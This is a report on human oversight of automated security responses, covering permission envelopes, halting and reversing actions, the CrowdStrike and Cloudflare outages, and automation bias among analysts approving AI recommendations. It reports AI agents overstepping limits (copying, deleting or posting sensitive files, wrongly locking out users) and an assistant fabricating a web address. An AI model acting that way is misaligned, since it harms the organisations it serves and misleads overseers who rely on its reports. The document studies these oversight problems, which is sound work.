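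Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, compares authorising an autonomous weapon's actions in advance to writing an advance care directive, in which people decide what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. Devitt argues that people can be responsible for a decision made this way if they were free to make it, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee its consequences. For systems too fast for people to follow, including cyber countermeasures, Devitt suggests slowing them down in simulations so that people can work through each decision beforehand.

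A SOC can do something similar by running the software in "shadow mode", where it records the actions it would have taken but does not take them. The owner can then look for actions that were permitted but foolish, such as blocking an address when the software should have disabled an account. Kang and colleagues list evidence from shadow mode as one of their conditions for showing that an organisation took proper care.

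Approving each action can also give a person little real control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control built into a weapon beforehand from "finger on the button" control during its use. It quotes the argument that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike exercises little judgement. A carefully designed limit can involve more human judgement than a hurried approval. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information impair people's decisions in a crisis, although they don't conclude that machines should replace people.

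This reply works well for laptops, but it covers only the harm that the software's own actions cause. An agent could take only permitted actions and still respond too weakly to a major theft, and no limit on isolating machines would prevent that loss. The owner needs to stage test attacks to find out how often this happens.

Permitted actions can also do more harm together than separately. Suppose two servers provide the same service, and either can run it alone. Isolating one is harmless, but isolating both causes an outage. The owner can prevent this by limiting how many servers are offline at once, but only after learning that the service needs one of the two. In a power grid shared by several companies, perhaps no single owner knows all such dependencies. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough and accepts that an advance agreement may not explain all their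 behaviour. The objection still stands where nobody can estimate the worst result of the permitted actions.

### When advance permission fails

Advance permission fails when an action is both urgent and irreversible. Ghanem would bar the machine from any action that falls outside the envelope and can't wait for approval. That prevents an irreversible mistake but lets the attack continue. Sometimes the organisation can redesign the action to make it reversible. In the matrix's email example, the agent can act alone if it moves suspicious messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them. A sudden shutdown that damages machinery has no such reversible version.

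Deciding in advance also fails when the envelope is too broad to reflect a real decision. In another of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, a company allows an agent to revoke login credentials across the whole organisation. Maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong, so employees' time-based login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks out legitimate users. The owner has set no limit on how many people the agent can affect and no exception for maintenance. Kang and colleagues would remove this power from the agent and require two people to approve its use.

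*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) predicts that AI will more likely gain authority through many narrow envelopes of permitted actions than as one universal operator. Narrow envelopes are easier to understand but take more work to maintain. A company with 40 of them, each renewed every three months, has to make 160 renewal decisions a year. If the owner signs the renewals without reading them, the envelopes are little better than one broad permission.

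Finally, a permission can become unsafe when the system it was written for changes. Suppose a manager lets software isolate a test server in March, and by October the same machine handles customers' payments. The software may still classify it as a test server and take it offline without asking. Replacing the agent's model can cause the same problem, because the permission was based on how the old model performed. The matrix therefore gives every permission an expiry date and treats a significant model change as a reason to reconsider it. Once a permission expires, the agent must again get approval before acting. If that happens on a Friday night, responses may be slow all weekend, so the owner should renew or withdraw each permission before it expires.

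## Stopping and undoing an automatic action

An action envelope limits what the software may do, but an action inside it can still be a mistake. A supervisor on the loop has four ways to intervene.

| Intervention | Effect | What the supervisor must see | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Cancels an action before it takes effect | The action, its target, the evidence and the time left | Less than the pause before the action |
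| Halt | Stops all further actions | How many actions the software has taken, and how fast | Seconds, once someone knows what to halt |
| Reversal | Restores the state before an action | The actions taken and the earlier state of each target | Seconds for an isolated laptop, days for a damaged one |
| Taking back a class of decisions | Makes one kind of action wait for a person from then on | The mistakes across many cases | Minutes to change a setting, perhaps weeks to notice the pattern |

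### What each intervention requires

A veto requires the software to pause between announcing an action and taking it. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead, whereas under case-by-case approval it would not. For the leaking file server, however, a 10-minute pause would raise the loss under automatic response from 30 to 63 per cent of the database.

That pause would often end before anyone had looked at the case, because even at three requests an hour, the reviewer in the earlier queue model answers only 39 per cent within 10 minutes. A pause long enough for the reviewer to reach nearly every case would also be long enough for ordinary approval. This may be why the experts Roch and colleagues interviewed struggled to find tasks that suited a veto. A veto works best for actions that are hard to undo but can wait, such as wiping a laptop that is already isolated.

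Halting the software prevents further mistakes but doesn't undo earlier ones. If faulty software isolates two laptops a minute and someone halts it after 20 minutes, 40 laptops are still offline. The supervisor needs a running count of isolations, because each one may look reasonable by itself. Halting the software also ends its protection against real attacks, so the SOC needs people ready to take over the software's decisions.

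To undo an automatic action, an analyst first needs a record of what the software did. Microsoft's Defender labels the devices and accounts it has contained and lists automatic and manual actions in one history, where an analyst can select an action and undo it. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, analysts can release a device after they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. Confirming that the device is safe may take hours, although releasing it takes only seconds.

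A supervisor who keeps reversing the same kind of automatic action should no longer let the software decide when to take it. In Defender, an administrator can exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection against serious attacks. Only security administrators and more senior roles can set these exclusions, so an analyst on the night shift may notice the repeated reversals but lack the authority to add one.

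### An isolation that ends by itself

Automatic expiry limits the cost of a mistake that nobody has noticed. Suppose software wrongly isolates a payment server, and each minute offline costs the company $3,000. If people need 40 minutes to notice and reverse the isolation, the mistake costs $120,000. If the isolation expires after 10 minutes unless someone renews it, it costs $30,000.

But if the attack is real and nobody renews the isolation, the attacker regains access after 10 minutes and keeps it until someone responds.

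| | Isolation lasts until people act | Isolation lapses after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | $120,000 in lost payments | $30,000 in lost payments |
| Real attack | Attacker stays cut off | Attacker regains access for 30 minutes |

Let p be the probability that the attack is real and X the damage an attacker could do in those 30 minutes. In a real attack the server has to go offline for repair anyway, so the lapse saves money only after a false alarm. Expiry is worthwhile when

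pX < (1 − p) × $90,000

At a probability of 10 per cent, expiry saves money on average if X is below $810,000, but at 80 per cent X must be below $22,500. A short expiry therefore suits isolations based on weak evidence. If the envelope already requires strong evidence before the software may act on the payment server, letting the isolation expire unattended is probably a mistake, even though the outage is expensive.

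In the file server example, isolation may give little protection if it lapses. The software isolates the server at minute 9, and the isolation ends at minute 19. If the thief is still connected, they take the remaining 70 per cent of the database over the next 21 minutes, finishing at minute 40, before the on-call analyst has had time to log in and read the case.

Network engineers have long used a similar safeguard. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes a setting that makes a device return to its previous configuration unless an engineer confirms the new one, by default within 10 minutes. If the change locks the engineer out and prevents a manual correction, the device still restores access automatically.

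Engineers sometimes forget to confirm a configuration change, and the device discards it. When one engineer complained that the device beeps only after discarding the changes, DeLong (2022) replied in *junos config commit question* that one command restores them. A security team that forgets to renew a server's isolation can't reverse the damage this way, because isolating the server again doesn't recover what the attacker took in between. The team needs a warning before the isolation lapses, early enough for someone to act on it.

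The owner could also set the software to reconnect the payment server when the 10 minutes end, but limit it to the few outside addresses it needs for payments. Most customers would get their service back, and an attacker would have fewer ways to send data out. Someone has to test beforehand that payments work under those limits.

### The CrowdStrike update

When a change affects many machines, engineers rely on rollback and staged release. Rollback returns machines to an earlier working version. Staged release sends a change to a small group first and extends it to the rest only if that group keeps working properly.

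Two well-documented outages show that both are necessary, because an authorised change can spread faster than anyone can observe its effects. Neither outage involved an AI decision or software trying to contain an attacker, but a new containment rule could spread just as fast if a company sent it to every machine at once.

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software has deep access to Windows so that it can block malicious programs early. In July 2024, CrowdStrike was releasing new versions of Falcon in stages and letting customers stay one or two versions behind. It released small files describing suspicious behaviour without these precautions, because they were meant to keep up with new threats.

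According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the file crashed Windows. The file required a comparison with a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory beyond the end of the list.

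Earlier files had not exposed the fault because they accepted any value for the 21st input. An automatic checker also approved the new file because it wrongly expected the program to supply 21 inputs. Several successful releases had increased CrowdStrike's trust in the process, although it had never tested the part that failed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. At that rate, the update would have affected more than a million devices even if CrowdStrike had withdrawn it after 10 minutes.

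Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many others kept crashing as they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* reports that people had to restart each affected device in safe mode and delete the file by hand. However, *You have been CrowdStruck* (Vrdoljak and Haberny, 2025) says that some devices recovered after several restarts, and that CrowdStrike had extended an improved remote repair to all customer environments by 23 July.

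By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors (the copies of Falcon on customers' machines) were online. CrowdStrike normally sees a variation of about 1 per cent from week to week, so this was close to normal. But the figure includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show what share of the crashed machines had recovered.

CrowdStrike now releases these files to a test group and then to successively larger groups, with time between stages to check for crashes or a surge in false alarms. Customers can delay updates on critical machines or keep them on a chosen version. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now recognise repeated crashes and switch the machine to safe mode without human help. A separate toolkit can repair machines that normal updates can't reach.

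### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites. In December 2025 it was defending customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. Its firewall needed to examine more of each incoming request, so engineers began raising how much it could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change in stages.

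During the release, the engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. Turning it off must have looked safe, because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic.

To turn it off, they used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The killswitch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule before. It triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and servers began returning errors instead of web pages. Cloudflare (2025) gives this timeline for 5 December:

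| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change starts to spread |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts report the problem |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | Service returns to normal |

The outage affected customers who account for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The change had reached every server two minutes before the first alert, so no supervisor could have stopped it partway. Deploying the change to 1 per cent of the network first would have left the rest untouched while the alerts arrived.

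The fast system also helped the recovery, because the reversal reached the whole network in only a minute. Of the outage's 25 minutes, 21 passed between the alerts and the reversal. Staged release would have limited the damage during those minutes, but emergency corrections may need a faster route.

Cloudflare had already suffered a similar outage on 18 November and had planned to release settings in stages, but had not finished the work. It announced in May 2026 that the work was complete. A system called Snapstone now releases most settings changes gradually, monitors the results and reverses harmful changes automatically. If a server receives settings it can't read, it keeps using the last ones that worked.

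Engineers also need to reach the controls during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a failure of its network could cut staff off from the tools they need to repair the network. The company created backup access to 18 important services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 employees on 7 April 2026.

### Why a halt may not restore service

Cloudflare had another outage while it was making these reforms. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task for cleaning up customers' internet addresses. Cloudflare announces blocks of these addresses to the rest of the internet so that traffic can find the customers' services. The task was meant to remove only blocks awaiting deletion, but a faulty request returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

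The deletions began at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare staff started looking into failures at 18:13, paged the responsible team at 18:21, and halted the task at 18:46. By then the task had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those it could have removed. If it worked at a steady rate, halting it at 18:13 would have saved about two-thirds of the withdrawn blocks, but staff first had to find out which task was responsible.

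Full recovery took until 23:03, more than four hours after the halt. Some customers could re-announce their addresses themselves. But for about 300 blocks, the task had also deleted the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to rebuild those settings across the network.

| Incident | Time until the company stopped or reversed the change | Time until recovery | Scale |
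|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99 per cent of sensors online within 11 days | 8.5 million devices |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 minutes | 25 minutes | Customers with 28 per cent of traffic |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes | About 1,100 address blocks |

The recovery times differ so much because some of the mistakes also damaged the means of repairing them. In December, the servers were still running and the earlier setting was available. CrowdStrike's update had disabled the machines that needed the correction, and the February task had deleted information needed for the repair. A SOC should therefore save the state of a machine or account before software changes it, and keep that record where the software can't delete it.

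Cloudflare plans to save such records and to add a circuit breaker that will automatically stop changes when they happen too quickly or affect too much of the network. The circuit breaker would shorten the 50 minutes without requiring anyone to identify the faulty task first. The limit of five isolated laptops a day in the earlier envelope works similarly.

### How large the first stage should be

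A small test group can reveal a fault that affects every machine, but it will often miss one that affects only a few. Suppose a new containment rule wrongly isolates one legitimate computer in 1,000 on its first day. A test group of 100 computers would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the mistake that day. A 95 per cent chance would require about 3,000 computers, the same number as for the sample of closed alerts. Many companies have fewer computers than that, so a vendor with many customers is better placed to run this test.

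The test group also has to resemble the rest of the company. If the IT department tests the rule only on its own laptops, it won't find out that the rule flags the finance department's monthly backup as theft. Even a group that includes finance could miss the problem if the test ends before the backup runs.

Waiting between stages delays protection. With five groups and an hour between them, the last group gets a new rule four hours after the first. That delay would have done CrowdStrike little harm in July 2024, because the file was only for collecting data. But against a worm as fast as Slammer, the last four groups would get the rule too late.

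An owner could let emergency rules that can do only limited harm skip the stages. For example, a rule that blocks one outside address for an hour could go to every computer at once, while a rule that isolates computers would still go out gradually. The emergency route also needs regular tests, because the Cloudflare killswitch failed when engineers used it on an unfamiliar type of rule.

### When a person should take back control

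After the software makes several mistakes, a supervisor may have to decide whether it should keep its authority. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this decision mathematically for an AI agent working on a long project, such as writing software. An "incident" in the model is an error by the agent, not a cyberattack.

The project is always either human-directed or autonomous. When it is human-directed, a person chooses what to do and how carefully to check the AI's suggestions. When it is autonomous, the AI chooses the actions, with only a small automatic safeguard. The model also tracks the project's quality, the time and recent errors.

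Errors tend to come in clusters in this model. An agent that misreads a file may base its next decisions on the misreading. In the simulations, the expected rate of each type of error is

λ = μ + (1 − e)H

Here μ is the error rate without earlier errors, H is the lingering effect of past errors, and e is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. Each error raises H, which then fades. Full checking removes the effect of past errors but leaves the basic rate μ, so people can't prevent every error.

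The model weighs the project's expected quality against the costs of human work, checking, errors, unpredictable results and handovers. Let G be the expected gain from changing who is in control, after counting all the costs except those of the handover itself. With the costs used in the simulations, the best rate of switching is

ν = (G − 0.20) / 0.30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. The 0.20 is the fee for each handover. The 0.30 comes from a separate penalty of 0.15ν² for switching aggressively. The formula gives the value of ν that makes ν(G − 0.20) − 0.15ν² as large as possible.

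Control therefore passes to the person only when the gain exceeds the handover fee. A gain of 0.15 is too small to trigger a handover. At a gain of 0.50, the handover rate is 1, so the average wait is one time unit in a project that lasts eight. The same fee applies when the person hands control back, which keeps control from switching back and forth over small differences.

Even at the maximum rate, the handover has a 14 per cent chance of taking longer than half a time unit. Yan and colleagues say the model describes continuing supervision, not an emergency stop. A critical incident may need an immediate override, which the model leaves out.

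The formula also assumes complete knowledge of the risks. For a more realistic test, Yan and colleagues trained software to decide using only the project's visible state and its recorded errors. Scores combine the project's benefits with all the costs, and higher is better. In simulations that began under AI control, the software scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. In those that began under human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping a person in charge.

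The best policy depended heavily on the cost of human work. In simulations that began under AI control, raising the fixed cost of human operation from 75 to 125 per cent of its normal value cut human control from 76 to 14 per cent of the time, and the average number of errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2. An "optimal" policy can therefore mean more errors in exchange for lower costs, and an organisation has to decide whether that is acceptable.

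Yan and colleagues also analysed archived records of real AI agents. One set contained 163 sessions in which agents worked on software projects. The researchers tested their forecasts on 78 of these, which contained 52 errors. A model that used past errors predicted the timing and type of new ones better than a similar model without that history. Past failures also helped to predict new ones in a second set of 950 runs of benchmark tasks.

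This evidence supports keeping a record of recent errors, but it is limited. Only 8 of the 78 test sessions had more than one error. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and neither set of records comes from a SOC.

The records don't show that human checking breaks a chain of errors, or that taking control when the model recommends it improves the result. The simulator assumes that checking works and that the supervisor learns of errors promptly. The second assumption is doubtful in a SOC, where a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed for weeks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such delays let errors build up before anyone takes over and may make continuous supervision more valuable.

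Fading memory could still improve simple rules by giving recent errors more weight. The Security Autonomy Matrix's limit of two false isolations in a quarter treats errors an hour apart the same as errors two months apart. If each error instead counted as one point that halved every day, two errors an hour apart would score almost 2, while two errors two months apart would score about 1. A SOC could suspend the permission at 1.5 and investigate the cluster before it grows. It would still need the quarterly limit to catch an agent that makes occasional mistakes for months.

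### How quickly an agent can repair its own mistakes

Software can detect and repair some mistakes before a person could read an alert. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system that checks an AI agent's work after relevant steps. If it finds harm, it makes the agent follow written instructions to contain the problem and restore a safe state. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

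In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR has the agent delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files remain there. A new rule then blocks later plans to copy system files into such folders.

Xiao and colleagues measured the average time for each stage with three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Agent | Detecting the incident | Containment and recovery | Writing a new rule |
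|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 7 seconds | 11 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Agent doing simulated household tasks | 9 seconds | 22 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Agent using a web browser | 12 seconds | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |

Detection and recovery together took 17 to 38 seconds. These times are for single steps in benchmark tasks, and Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing them with figures for real breaches, such as dwell time. An agent can delete a copied file in seconds, but a company may need days to find every machine an intruder has used.

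The browser agent repaired 98 per cent of incidents when it had written recovery instructions, compared with 77 per cent when it didn't. Without them, it also took about a third longer. This is a good reason for a SOC to write and test the steps for reversing an action before allowing software to take it.

The checks raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the agents failed to complete 32 of those tasks for other reasons. The checks also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer. This delay would add to a SOC's response time if the software checked each step before continuing.

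The coding agent's mistakes had irreversible consequences in 18 of the 25 categories tested, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, so Xiao and colleagues did not count recovery in those categories. There, AIR could only try to prevent the mistake from happening again. When a language model wrote the recovery instructions, it sometimes included impossible steps, such as restoring a deleted file.

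AIR also relies on the agent to recognise and repair its own mistake. If the agent has misunderstood which files are sensitive, that misunderstanding may affect its check too. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person or a separate checker when the agent's confidence is low, but this would miss mistakes the agent makes confidently.

### When there is no way back

The ability to stop or undo an automatic action gives little protection if most of the harm happens in the first minute, before anyone notices it. Microsoft says a security team can undo every automatic action Defender takes to disrupt an attack. Even if that is true, if Defender disconnects a payment server, reconnecting it doesn't recover the payments lost while it was offline.

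They also fail when the undo path depends on the system that failed. If software isolates the server that analysts use to log in to their security tools, the button for reconnecting it may still work, but nobody can reach it. Microsoft reduces this risk for individual computers by keeping an isolated device connected to the Defender service, so an analyst can still release it remotely. That connection doesn't help if Defender is unavailable or the computer can't start, so the SOC also needs a separate way in that it has tested with the main system switched off.

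## Whether human reviewers still exercise judgement

Approval, veto and reversal all rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong. The break-even formula for isolating a machine also assumed that a person, once available, always decides correctly. But suppose the software recommends isolating the file server, and the analyst approves within five seconds without checking whether the transfer was scheduled. The log records a human decision, but the analyst has only delayed what the software would have done alone.

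### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes two kinds of error that this bias leads to. An analyst makes an error of commission by isolating a healthy server because the software recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a theft because the software raised no alarm.

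Reviewers become complacent when the system is usually right. Suppose 99 of every 100 recommendations are correct and a proper check takes six minutes. An analyst who checks all 100 spends ten hours finding one mistake. Skipping the checks may be sensible if the mistake would only disconnect a laptop for an hour, but checking is worth ten hours of the analyst's time if the mistake would shut down the production database at a cost of $200,000.

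Volume makes this worse because analysts who see too many alerts, most of them false, pay less attention to each one, a problem known as alert fatigue. Permission requests have a similar effect, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that attention can decline unnoticed long before anything fails, because a careless approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

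Analysts who read only finished reports also get little practice reading the logs behind them, and may eventually lose the ability to tell a bad report from a good one.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. The study's funding included German public research money and support from the company nicos AG. Of the five language-model risks discussed, over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all interviews. One SOC manager described colleagues who find that a model works well and skip a review because it is easier: "And then they skip it again and again." A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the output. These are opinions and recollections, so they don't show how often reviews fail.

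### Why reliable automation makes the job harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they can't automate, which tend to be the rarest and hardest. The operators also get little practice at ordinary control, so they are less prepared to take over when the automation fails. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice they get. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same argument about people who oversee AI agents.

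Geer proposes giving machines the 90 per cent of threats that follow known patterns. A new SOC analyst would then face the unusual 10 per cent without having learned from the routine cases.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, many of them from aviation. Complacency appeared mainly when people had to divide their attention among several tasks. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions did not prevent it. Requiring two people to approve an action, as Kang and colleagues do for customer-facing services, may add less protection than it seems to, because both may trust the same software.

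Roch and colleagues caution that much of the research on human-AI cooperation is based on novices doing general tasks. Security experts may behave differently, partly because experts tend to be more sceptical of advice from algorithms.

Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions but does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

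### Trials with security analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product, an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails and earned more for speed and accuracy. One group worked unaided, and another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. A third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved.

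Analysts who saw the verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group. This figure assumes that the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless without anyone reading them. About 83 per cent of the gain came from this sorting, and the rest came from the verdicts and explanations.

The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes for each analyst: a malicious email with the agent verdict "harmless" and a harmless email with the verdict "malicious". Each verdict came with a plausible but false explanation.

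| Agent's verdict | Correct? | Analysts who agreed after seeing it | Unaided analysts who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Yes | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | No | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Yes | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | No | 46% | 17% |

Analysts were much more likely to miss a malicious email after a false "harmless" verdict, while false "malicious" verdicts had only a small effect that could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept "malicious" verdicts, and that having them check "harmless" ones brings little benefit.

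The second conclusion depends on how much harm a missed email does. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent wrongly dismisses 24 of those. At the trial's rates, analysts who saw the "harmless" verdicts would catch 13 of the 24, and analysts who judged the same emails unaided would catch 20. But the unaided analysts would raise about 300 false alarms, compared with 120 for those who saw the verdicts. If nobody reads the dismissed emails, the SOC avoids that work but misses all 24.

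A second randomised trial found large benefits from AI help. For *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had 148 participants investigate two alerts, either by hand or with software from Dropzone AI, which supported the study. On the first alert, 97 per cent of those with the software reached the right conclusion, compared with 68 per cent of those working by hand. On the second, 85 per cent did, compared with 63 per cent. Those with the software were also 45 per cent faster on the first alert and 61 per cent faster on the second.

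The participants with AI help also stayed more thorough. The completeness of their investigations fell by 16 per cent between the first alert and the second, compared with 29 per cent for those working by hand. But the association's accounts don't describe any test in which the AI gave deliberately wrong advice. An analyst who copied a correct verdict without thinking would have scored as well as one who checked it, so these results can't show whether people were still exercising judgement.

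### What analysts do with real tickets

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report but can't change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real alert tickets.

The analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text in 91 per cent of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent. They deleted its recommended action in about a third of tickets. Often they had context the assistant lacked. For example, fifteen alerts it marked as uncertain concerned a type of network tunnel that would look odd in many companies but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

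These analysts did overrule the assistant, but nearly always in the same direction. The study's figures imply that they changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one, and accepted all 38 of the assistant's "benign" verdicts. Since most alerts are harmless, they may well have been right. But any attack the assistant had dismissed would be among those 38, and nobody independently checked them. In Bono's trial, too, false reassurance misled people most.

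One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the assistant had made it up. The analyst was paying attention, but other analysts may have missed similar fabrications, and this case doesn't show how many.

The analysts also came to depend on the assistant. Its three heaviest users estimated that it saved them 30 to 50 per cent of their time, and one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." An interviewee in Thurner and colleagues' study feared that SOCs would produce a generation of analysts who can't function without language models. Neither study tested analysts' unaided skill before and after they started using these tools, so a loss of skill in SOCs is plausible but unmeasured.

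How analysts use a model probably affects what they learn. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group, 31 per cent, involved understanding, analysing or generating commands. An analyst who asks what a command does still has to decide whether it is part of an attack, and may recognise the command next time.

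### How often people approve an agent's requests

Programming agents provide much more approval data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same high approval rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only about one of the dangerous ones.

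To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, and it would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 14 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

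Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so a person would have added very little as a second check.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with its own checker. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and analysts defending their employer's network might take more care. But low stakes alone don't explain why the testers did worse as the number of requests grew.

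According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files. Weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what approval would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A SOC analyst has the same problem if a request names a containment procedure but not the machines it will disconnect.

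People who let an agent's actions be approved automatically may still be supervising it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be moving from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is closer to human-on-the-loop oversight.

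### Does the form of cooperation matter more than a person's presence?

Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, compared four ways of managing a simulated chemical spill in a city. Six people with experience in fields such as emergency response, chemical engineering and logistics worked in teams of three. The study also used five AI agents. The results are averages over 20 runs of each arrangement.

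| Arrangement | Casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Resources sent wrongly | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 185 | 55 | 8% | 68 |
| AI alone | 240 | 24 | 43% | – |
| AI writes a plan, one person accepts or rejects it | 113 | 42 | 19% | 81 |
| People and AI share information and tasks | 32 | 30 | 5% | 25 |

In the last arrangement, people and agents worked from the same live information, and software assigned tasks by skill and workload. The agents had to give reasons and evidence, and people could take over or reassign any task. When the researchers removed the explanations and the structured feedback, casualties rose to about 120, slightly more than with accept-or-reject approval.

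If the results are taken at face value, both the person and the form of cooperation reduced casualties. Adding a person who could only accept or reject plans cut casualties by 53 per cent (127) compared with the AI alone. Moving to the richer arrangement cut the remainder by 72 per cent, though this was a smaller absolute reduction (81).

The evidence is too weak to rely on these numbers. The accept-or-reject arrangement gave the decision to one person, while the richer one used three, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the form of cooperation from that of the number of people. If the six experts shared the runs equally, each took part in about 30. The paper doesn't report the order of the runs, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers were testing their own system, and the effects are unusually large. The paper also still describes one of its figures as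 a placeholder and names no funder.

It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to a SOC. The participants had no security tasks, and no attacker was trying to deceive them. Sharing tasks might help in an investigation that lasts hours, but not if a worm spreads before the team looks at the screen.

Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of over a hundred studies gives better evidence against relying on a person's mere presence. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey's finding that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses on decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than people and improved it when people were better. Wilson and colleagues, whose work had EU funding, use "humanwashing" to mean describing a system as having a human in the loop to make it sound safe, without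 showing what that person achieves.

People can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. If analysts in a SOC similarly ignored good recommendations, training them to be more suspicious would make the problem worse.

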